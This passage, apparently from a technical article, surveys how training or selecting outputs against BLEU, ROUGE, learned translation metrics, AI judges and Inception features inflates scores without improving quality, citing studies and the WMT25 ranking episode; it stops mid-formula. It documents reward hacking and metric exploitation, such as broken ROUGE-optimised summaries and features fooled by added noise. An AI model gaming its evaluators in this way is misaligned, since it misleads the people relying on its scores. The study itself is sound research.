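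Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER raised the score on all three tasks they tried, including German-to-English translation, where BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73. They collected no human ratings, but they scored their headline-writing models on a metric not used in training. Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 and lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1 and BLEU to 9.32. They took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test would use. It also means that some of the ROUGE gain was specific to ROUGE, since BLEU, which also measures word overlap, fell when the model was trained on ROUGE-2.

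### How overlap can rise as meaning is lost

Suppose the reference translation is "the committee did not approve the new budget on Monday", and the model samples two translations:

- "the panel rejected the new budget on Monday", which is correct.
- "the committee did approve the new budget on Monday", which says the opposite.

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared single words | 6 of 8 | 9 of 9 |
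| Shared two-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Shared three-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Shared four-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Length penalty | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.67 |

If the baseline is the average of the two scores, 0.545, training raises the probability of the wrong translation and lowers that of the correct one. BLEU counts the missing "not" as one absent word in ten, and it penalises "panel" and "rejected" because they aren't in the reference.

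No model can reproduce the reference every time, and BLEU determines which departures from it lower the score least. Human ratings of trained systems, rather than a single sentence, are needed to show whether the cases in which more overlap does not mean a better translation outweigh the many in which it does.

Gulrajani and colleagues cited two papers for their claim that higher BLEU or ROUGE scores don't necessarily lead to better human ratings. Both papers support the claim, but their results are quite different.

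### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the neural system that Google developed to replace its phrase-based one, which assembled translations from stored fragments. Google's researchers first trained their models with the next-word loss, then refined them with reinforcement learning until BLEU stopped improving on a development set, a separate collection of sentences used for tuning.

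The reward was GLEU, a close relative of BLEU, because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference. It divides this count by the total number of one- to four-word sequences in the output, and separately by the total in the reference, and takes the smaller result. In the budget example, the wrong translation scores 0.71 and the correct one 0.44. The baseline was the average score of 15 sampled translations. The objective still included the next-word loss, with a small weight.

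The researchers tested single models, averaging the scores of eight, and ensembles that combined eight models to produce each translation.

| System | BLEU before refinement | BLEU after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| English to French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English to French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English to German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English to German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |

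The single German models gained about 0.4 points on the development set, but the gain disappeared on the test set. The French gain carried over to new sentences, so only a different measure of quality could show whether the translations had improved.

For French, people fluent in both languages rated four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average rating was 3.87 for the best phrase-based system, 4.46 for the neural ensemble before refinement, 4.44 after refinement, and 4.82 for the human reference. Refinement raised BLEU by 0.81 points but left the ratings practically unchanged.

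This result shows neither improvement nor harm in human ratings, because a difference of 0.02 on a seven-point scale is negligible and the published averages have no margins of error. The researchers suggested three explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters value.

The unrefined neural ensemble beat the phrase-based system by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would add only about 0.14 rating points. This estimate is rough, because the rate comes from comparing two very different kinds of system and may not apply here.

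Refinement may also have taught the models something useful that the system could already do another way. When generating a translation, Google's system can correct for length and penalize leaving parts of the source untranslated. On the French development set, refinement raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 without these adjustments, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with the best settings for each model. The researchers attributed the smaller gain to reinforcement learning having already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence. Readers want complete translations, so part of the BLEU gain was probably a real improvement, though one the adjustments already provided.

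Google's researchers did not use reinforcement learning in their experiments on the company's own, much larger datasets. They said the results cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning improved real translation quality rather than just BLEU.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found a clear loss of quality when they trained on ROUGE alone. They used CNN and Daily Mail news articles with the outlets' own summaries. They started from a model trained with the next-word loss and continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training favoured sampled summaries that scored higher than the second summary.

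They also trained a model on a mixed objective,

L = γ·L_RL + (1 − γ)·L_ML,

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_ML is the next-word loss and γ is 0.9984. The large value of γ mainly compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so it does not mean that the next-word loss had almost no influence.

The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Five people recruited online rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters did not know which model had written each summary.

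| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest human ratings, so an evaluator who relied on either score would have chosen it. The model trained on both ROUGE and the next-word loss came narrowly first on ROUGE-2, but the ROUGE-only model still scored higher than the one trained on the next-word loss alone, even though readers preferred the latter.

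The most common fault in the ROUGE-only summaries was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. In one example about a Formula One race, the ROUGE-only summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the next-word model, but ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", followed by single words and stray full stops. A likely reason is that ROUGE-L counts shared words in the right order even when other words separate them, so a loose "in" or "the" can still add to the match. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

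The mixed model beat the next-word model on every ROUGE score and on both human ratings, though by only about 0.3 points on each rating scale. Adding ROUGE to the objective therefore did not lower the human ratings and may have raised them. The next-word loss penalizes broken sentences because human-written summaries rarely contain them. Including it corrected an error that ROUGE did not penalize, but gave up nearly half the ROUGE-1 gain.

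Neither rating scale measured factual accuracy. In the Formula One example, the mixed summary reads fairly well but says that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense and has no basis in the article.

These results are stronger evidence of harm than Google's, but they apply only to training on ROUGE alone. Google's objective also kept the next-word loss, which may be one reason its translations did not deteriorate in the same way.

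### Selecting summaries by ROUGE

Reinforcement learning can damage a model for reasons largely unrelated to the metric, such as unstable training. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. It also depends only on how a metric ranks the candidates, so researchers can use it to compare metrics with different scales.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with learned reward models as ways of choosing among generated summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate the summaries that posters had written themselves, generated up to 2,048 candidates. The researchers selected the best candidate by ROUGE and, separately, by each of three reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries. People then compared the selected summaries with the posters' own.

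Quality under ROUGE peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level than under any of the reward models, and it fell much faster with further selection. Optimising against a reward model could also make quality rise and then fall, a pattern that Gao and colleagues later measured. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, heavy optimisation of an earlier reward model produced summaries that people liked less and less as the predicted reward rose.

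ROUGE predicted human preferences poorly even before selection. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it agreed with a human judge 57.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A measure of how much each summary copied from the post agreed 58.0% of the time, and the larger reward model 70.8%. On summaries from a better model, trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

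The references were the posters' own summaries, and their quality was part of the problem. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to these references 61% of the time. A system that reproduced every reference exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score, but people would still prefer that model's summaries more often.

The comparison gives the reward models one advantage, because they were trained on the judgements of people hired for the same project and taught the same criteria as the final judges. Stiennon and colleagues used those judgements to define quality, and their own judgements agreed with them 77% of the time. Another group of readers might have favoured the reward models by a smaller margin.

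### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

More recent work has found that word overlap can be a good training reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train language models to follow general instructions, such as requests to write or explain something. Such requests have many good answers, and a reference can be only one of them.

The first test was whether BLEU agreed with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With references from five strong language models, it agreed 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was over 72%, but with one from a very small Qwen model it was 60.9%, lower than for always picking the longer answer.

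The training prompts came from a collection of 50,000, most of them writing tasks. People wrote 45% of the references in this collection, and language models wrote the rest. Training used only the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and uses the group's average score as the baseline.

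Chang and colleagues compared BLEU, the 8-billion-parameter reward model and random numbers as rewards for GRPO. They also tried supervised training on the references with the next-word loss. GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, judged the results on four benchmarks, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
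| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models and, on two of them, came close to training with the reward model. The benchmark scores did not use BLEU, so these gains cannot come from testing on the training reward. Random rewards had little effect on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement did not come from GRPO alone.

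Two human annotators also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both were co-authors of the paper, but the answers were unlabelled and they had not seen any outputs beforehand. Their agreement was only fair. The results make a collapse like the one Paulus and colleagues observed very unlikely, but the test is too small to establish that the two rewards are equally good.

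An automatic fact-checking measure gave similar results. On two sets of questions that call for long answers, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 and 54.2, while the model trained with a reward model scored 87.0 and 50.5. On a set of shorter questions, their scores were nearly the same.

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for their success where earlier attempts had struggled. Their experiments most strongly support the role of references. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources, the average benchmark score was 45.3 with the original mixture of human and model answers, 42.4 with Claude's answers, and 34.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, barely above the starting model. Gemini is a strong model, but in the earlier agreement test its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being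 compared, and that difference in length makes overlap a poor signal.

The starting models also matter because a modern pretrained model seldom writes broken sentences, so rewarding overlap reinforces them less often. Among several fluent answers, the one that shares more word sequences with a good reference is more likely to have the right facts and format. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that scored higher on BLEU gave the correct figure of 6.1 billion and labelled the two languages as the reference did. Chang and colleagues found much weaker agreement between BLEU scores and human judgments on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

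The supervised results also limit how much can be credited to BLEU. With the same number of training steps, supervised training on the references worked better than training on BLEU for both Qwen models and about equally well for Llama. Much of the useful information was evidently in the references, and training on BLEU was one way of passing it to the model.

BLEU is still not a safe way to compare models trained on it with other models, because training on BLEU may raise a model's score more than its quality.

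Translation researchers have largely stopped relying on overlap scores for such comparisons. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) left out BLEU and chrF, a similar score based on character sequences. They explained that both had matched human judgments poorly for years and were especially misleading for comparing different types of system. They ranked the entries with two learned metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, until human ratings could replace them for the leading systems. They also warned that systems built using COMET or MetricX would get artificially high scores.

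## Why switching to a related metric is not enough: translation and AI judges

Learned metrics predict human ratings of translations better than BLEU does, so developers use them both to build and to test translation systems. Most developers know that a system's score on a metric used to build it means little, so they usually report a different metric. For example, they might choose translations with MetricX and publish their COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues doubted that this works, because most translation metrics have similar architectures and training data and may therefore share errors.

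### How minimum Bayes risk decoding works

Much of the evidence comes from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system samples several candidate translations, scores each one with a chosen metric using the others as stand-in references, and outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

Suppose the source sentence means that a shop has not yet sent a parcel, and the system samples three translations:

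- A: "the shop has not sent the parcel yet"
- B: "the shop does not have the parcel yet"
- C: "the shop does not have the parcel"

This example uses a simple overlap metric, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two candidates. A and B have eight words each and share six, so their overlap is 12/16, or 0.75.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
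|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.75 | – | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.93 | – | 0.80 |

The system outputs B, although only A is correct. B wins because two of the three candidates contain the same mistake and this metric does not use the source sentence. If C had been "the shop has not sent the parcel", A would have won with an average of 0.84. MBR decoding usually helps because a good model makes most of its mistakes only occasionally, so most candidates tend to have any given detail right.

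The metric is usually learned, so it can score two translations as similar when they have the same meaning but different wording. A related method, quality-estimation (QE) decoding, is best-of-n selection with a quality-estimation model. It scores each candidate once, so 128 candidates need 128 scores, whereas MBR decoding scores every pairing and needs about 16,000.

### Choosing with one metric and scoring with another

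Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the usual precaution. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, generate 128 translations of each sentence in test sets for 14 language pairs. They used each of 17 metrics, a few of which cover only African or Indian languages, to choose among the 128, and scored the chosen translations with the other metrics too. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step without using a metric. The table gives some of the average scores. XCOMET is a later COMET metric.

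| Metric used to choose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| Sentence BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |

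On every metric, the translations chosen with that metric scored highest. Part of the gain sometimes carried over to other learned metrics. Choosing with MetricX raised the XCOMET score by 3.2 points, about 40% of the gain from choosing with XCOMET, but slightly lowered the COMET-22 and BLEURT scores. Choosing with any learned metric lowered the BLEU score.

A higher score on a second metric could mean that the translations are better or that both metrics score the same mistakes too highly. Metric scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Kovacs and colleagues also collected human ratings.

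### What human raters found

The human evaluation covered 400 text segments for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. Raters marked every error by type and severity, and the marks added up to a score from 0 (no errors) to 25. The same rater judged every version of a given segment, so that a strict or lenient rater would affect all methods equally.

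Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. For four combinations of metric and language pair, raters found the chosen translations significantly worse than the greedy ones, although they scored significantly better on other learned metrics. The four combinations included MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE, its reference-free version, for English to Malayalam. Overall, raters scored the translations chosen with MetricX-QE lower than the greedy ones, but those translations scored higher on six other learned metrics. A developer who chose translations with MetricX-QE and evaluated them with any of those six would have reported an improvement that the raters did not find.

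In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, a customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped. The greedy translation from Chinese was accurate: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon". MetricX and XCOMET both selected a version saying that the seller does not have the item in stock, which the rater gave 10 points for inaccuracy. Both metrics scored this version above the greedy one even when it was compared with the human reference, while COMET-22 scored it below. XCOMET shared this mistake with MetricX, which comes from another developer, but not with COMET-22, which is from the same family. An evaluator cannot tell from two metrics' names or families which errors they share.

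Selecting translations with a single metric tended to improve fluency in widely used languages but reduce accuracy in most of the language pairs. For Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding contributes to this pattern when the metric compares candidates only with each other, as in the parcel example, because a fluent mistake can be chosen if enough candidates repeat it.

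In earlier studies by Freitag and colleagues (2022, 2023) and Tomani and colleagues (2023), human raters instead preferred translations chosen by MBR or QE decoding to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think that translation systems have since improved too much for these methods to help in the same way. In the studies by Freitag and colleagues, raters preferred the human references to the systems' translations, whereas Gemini's greedy translations received better ratings than the references in all six language pairs. If these methods mainly made older systems' translations more fluent, they would do little for a model that already writes fluently.

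This explanation fits the shared-error model, because when nearly all candidates are good, their scores differ mainly through error. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody repeated the new experiment with an older translation system. The human evaluation also used only one translation model and one rater per translation.

The metrics were still of some use. Kovacs and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each metric ordered the rated translations. Tau is a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. MetricX scored 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.07 for English to German. Selection can still help if the metrics' errors partly cancel when several are combined. Raters significantly preferred translations chosen by averaging several metrics' rankings over greedy ones.

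### Score distortions in individual sentences

Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern with Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation. For English to Chinese, they sampled 20 candidates per sentence from the 7-billion-parameter version and chose one with MBR decoding.

| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
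| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. Between two ordinary systems, a COMET difference that large would usually mean people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. That rule does not apply here because the translations were chosen using COMET. The fall in BLEU does not prove that they got worse, since it may only reflect different wording. COMET and BLEURT disagreed about which selections were improvements, but in the other three translation directions tested, every pair of learned metrics agreed.

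To see where the averages came from, Pombal and colleagues compared changes sentence by sentence. They first looked at the improvement from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding, which uses no metric. COMET and chrF (the score based on character sequences) moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences.

They then compared COMET decoding with greedy decoding on the smaller model. The two metrics still agreed on about 63% of sentences, but for many of the others, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. The inflation was therefore concentrated in a minority of sentences, so someone checking a handful of translations could easily miss it.

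BLEURT decoding caused a similar but weaker shift in COMET, even though COMET was not used to choose the translations. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations. Pombal and colleagues also repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT24, comparing GPT-4's translations with those Tower-v2 produced by COMET decoding. COMET was inflated relative to the human scores in the same way, so the shift was not just a quirk of chrF.

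Training on a learned metric can have more extreme effects than using one in decoding. Yan and colleagues (2023), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations with high scores. MBR and QE decoding only select from translations the model already produces, which limits how strange the selected one can be. Training has no such limit, so extremal Goodhart is a greater danger.

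### Filtering training data

Metrics affect evaluation less when developers use them only to filter the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy learned from a random sample, and each of the others learned from the examples that a different quality-estimation metric scored highest. The selected sets overlapped little. The table shows the results for English to Chinese, using the reference-free versions of XCOMET and MetricX.

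| Data chosen by | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 21.70 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 24.16 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

All three filters beat random sampling on all four measures, including BLEU, which had fallen sharply when learned metrics were used to select outputs, so filtering probably did improve the translations. But each learned metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data filtered with that metric, so these metrics cannot show which filter is best. Switching to the reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX would not have helped, because each gave its highest score to the model trained on data filtered with its reference-free counterpart.

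### The WMT25 competition

The 2025 round of WMT, the yearly translation competition, was a large real-world test. Thirty-six teams submitted systems, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. There were too many for human evaluation, so the organisers ranked all the systems automatically and used that ranking to choose which ones human raters would evaluate.

Their method, AutoRank, combined five scores for most language pairs. Two came from MetricX and XCOMET, which compared the translations with references where these were available, and one from CometKiwi, a quality-estimation model. The other two came from AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. These are general language models that graded translations in response to a prompt called GEMBA. To put the scores on one scale, the organisers calculated

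z = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

for each metric and averaged the five results with equal weight. They then stretched the averages so that the best system received 1 and the worst of N systems received N. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages for which nobody had established that learned metrics were reliable, they used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

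The organisers hoped that different kinds of metric would have different faults. However, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025) that developers had optimised some systems for the metrics in AutoRank. They added that learned metrics often correlate strongly with each other, and that some teams had used the GEMBA method itself as a training reward.

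Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's 7-billion-parameter system, came first on AutoRank for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters then judged 16 of the pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that they placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first among the machine systems, alone or tied, in 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first in two, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table compares the two systems on some of the pairs that raters scored out of 100.

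| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

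Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system that AutoRank overrated. Raters scored it above Gemini for English to Chinese, and in ten language pairs it was the best entry in the constrained category, which required published weights and at most 20 billion parameters. But for Japanese, it fell from first in AutoRank to a group tied for roughly eighth in the raters' ranking.

The result for Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme, but it has another likely explanation. The four systems with the best AutoRank scores all received human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, received 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. They say quality-estimation metrics would probably not detect this, because such metrics usually have no information about which language the translation should be in. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language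 model that the organisers added, scored only 2.0. A metric with this fault would give misleading scores even if no system had been trained on it.

### Did the rewards cause the gap?

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers described its training in their own paper. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, first trained it on translations written by other language models, then used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the BLEU experiments on instruction following, to maximise

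reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek,

where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3. They also trained a second model, with the same reward, to select or combine translations from five candidates. They used several measures because earlier work had found problems with optimising a single metric.

Two of the three measures were closely related to metrics in AutoRank, though none was identical. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the developers used XCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek-V3, while AutoRank used the smaller XCOMET-XL and the same prompt with two other language models. Like XCOMET, AutoRank's other two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, were trained to imitate human quality ratings.

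The separate scores for English to Czech fit the idea that errors carried over between learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini by 0.639 to 0.574 on XCOMET, and also led on MetricX and CometKiwi, which were not in its reward. Gemini scored higher with both AI judges and in the human evaluation, though its lead with Command A was only 0.1 points. Averaging the five automatic scores did not remove the error, because all three learned metrics ranked the two systems in the wrong order and separated them more clearly than the judges did.

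Kocmi and colleagues say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the rewards. Establishing the cause would require human ratings of the system trained with and without these rewards, but Zheng and colleagues reported no human ratings of their own.

Kocmi and colleagues saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or selection. Laniqo, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, scored 0.608 on XCOMET for English to Czech, well above Gemini, but its human score was 66.1 against Gemini's 88.7. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave Laniqo only 69.9. But using a metric to build a system evidently does not always inflate its automatic ranking. Algharb also used MBR decoding and quality estimation, yet raters placed it first for English to Chinese, where its AutoRank was 4.2.

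AutoRank also underrated some general-purpose models. Claude 4 had an AutoRank of 8.7 for English to Russian, but human raters placed it in a tie for third. This may be partly because overrating optimised systems pushes the others down the ranking. Learned metrics could also score the way these models translate too low, even when no competitor has optimised for those metrics.

Tencent publicised the automatic result before the human results appeared in November. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), published in September, cited the competition to present the company's models as state of the art, and The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* repeated the claim of first place in 30 of 31 language pairs.

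For the next competition, WMT (2026) stopped using automatic metrics to select systems for human evaluation. The organisers planned to have raters judge every main submission except obviously broken systems, and decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They also recommended Hunyuan, the previous year's top constrained system, as a starting point for new entries. A team that followed this advice could build a system influenced by XCOMET and DeepSeek-V3 without using either itself.

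### AI judges and their relatives

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of learned metrics. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere evaluated its translation model with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded accuracy and fluency separately without reference translations. Cohere used test data released after the translation model was finished. According to the paper, XCOMET and MetricX no longer match human evaluation well, and Cohere saw the same problem in its internal tests.

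*Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that on WMT26 data, judges based on language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and XCOMET. TransRubric, the judge introduced in the paper, scored 0.920 for agreement with human rankings of systems, close to the best judge's 0.924. These results support using AI judges on ordinary translations, but they do not establish that a judge would remain accurate for a system trained to maximize that judge's scores.

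Pombal and colleagues tested this by using two AI judges for MBR decoding from Chinese to English. Prometheus 2 is a general-purpose judge, and InstructScore specialises in evaluating text against a reference. Higher scores are better in every column, even where they are negative.

| Judge or metric used to choose | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
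| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

When either judge selected the translations, its own score rose a lot and the other judge's score rose slightly, while COMET and chrF both fell. A developer who selected with one judge and reported the other's score would therefore have seen an apparent improvement. The test included no human ratings, so the translations may have improved in ways that COMET and chrF did not detect. Even so, given this disagreement, a higher score from one AI judge is not enough to confirm a gain from selecting with another.

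Newer selection methods may be more accurate. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that selects translations by comparing candidates in a round-robin vote. Its choices matched human judgments much better than those of standard metric-based decoding. Scoring the system with the same vote that selected its translations would still be direct interference.

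A judge can also be biased towards a model even if nobody has optimised that model for the judge. Pombal and colleagues cite 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues and by Verga and colleagues, which found that AI judges tend to favour text from their own model family, a bias called self-preference. Agrawal and colleagues found the same in translation that year. One possible reason is that related models learned from much the same data, so a judge may treat their wording and mistakes as natural. Wang and colleagues' reward models had a similar family bias before any optimisation.

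Training can spread this bias to models from other families. Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of its style and errors. If the existing model, or a closely related one, acts as the judge, the new model may get an unfair advantage even if the judge was never part of its reward. Researchers call this preference leakage. DeepSeek-V3 supplied both example translations and part of the reward for Shy-hunyuan-MT, so using it as the judge would have combined this advantage with the one gained by optimising for the judge directly.

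WMT25 avoided that by using GPT-4.1 and Command A as its judges. But both models were also entered in the competition, so each graded its own translations and the other's. Kocmi and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check for self-preference. For English to Czech, GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 89.7 and Command A's 82.5, a gap of 7.2 points. Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations higher, at 84.2 to 78.2, a gap of 6.0. For English to Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1's translations led by 4.1 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge and by 2.6 when Command A was. The larger gaps under GPT-4.1 could reflect slight self-preference, but its scores were also more spread out, which would enlarge any gap.

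For Czech, Command A gave GPT-4.1 the highest score, and GPT-4.1 ranked itself second. In the human evaluation, GPT-4.1 tied for roughly seventh place. The human ratings came from a single annotator, so the exact position is uncertain, but both judges may well have overrated GPT-4.1's Czech. A judge from another company avoids direct self-preference, but it can still make the same errors as a judge from the model's own family.

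## Image and speech generators trained on the measure that scores them

Most metrics for generated images depend on a fixed, pretrained network. FID, for example, compares generated and real images only by their Inception features. If a developer trains a generator on those same features, the loss and the metric share that network's errors. Researchers have recently made such training practical, and it has produced both real improvements and clear cases of exploitation of the metric.

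### Changes that do not affect the features

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, which Inception reduces to 2,048 features. The features respond linearly to very small changes in the image, so at least 194,560 independent directions of change have no effect on them. A loss computed from the features has no slope in these directions, so training on it does nothing to remove defects that lie along them.

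Some defects lower the loss. Suppose one feature responds to fine texture, and its average is 5 for real images and 4 for generated ones. Adding faint noise that raises the generated average to 5 would remove the difference but make the images look worse. Training on the features would push the generator towards adding this noise. A frozen network can't learn to detect the noise, but a GAN's discriminator could, because it keeps training alongside the generator.

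*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to expect large blind spots in Inception. The network learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so it could discard anything that didn't help with that task. Only one linear step separates its features from its class scores. Classifiers of this kind also rely more on texture than on shape.

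### Noise with near-perfect Inception Scores

The earliest demonstrations used the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016. For each generated image x, Inception gives a probability p(y|x) to every class y. With p(y) for the average of these probabilities over all generated images, the score is

IS = exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))),

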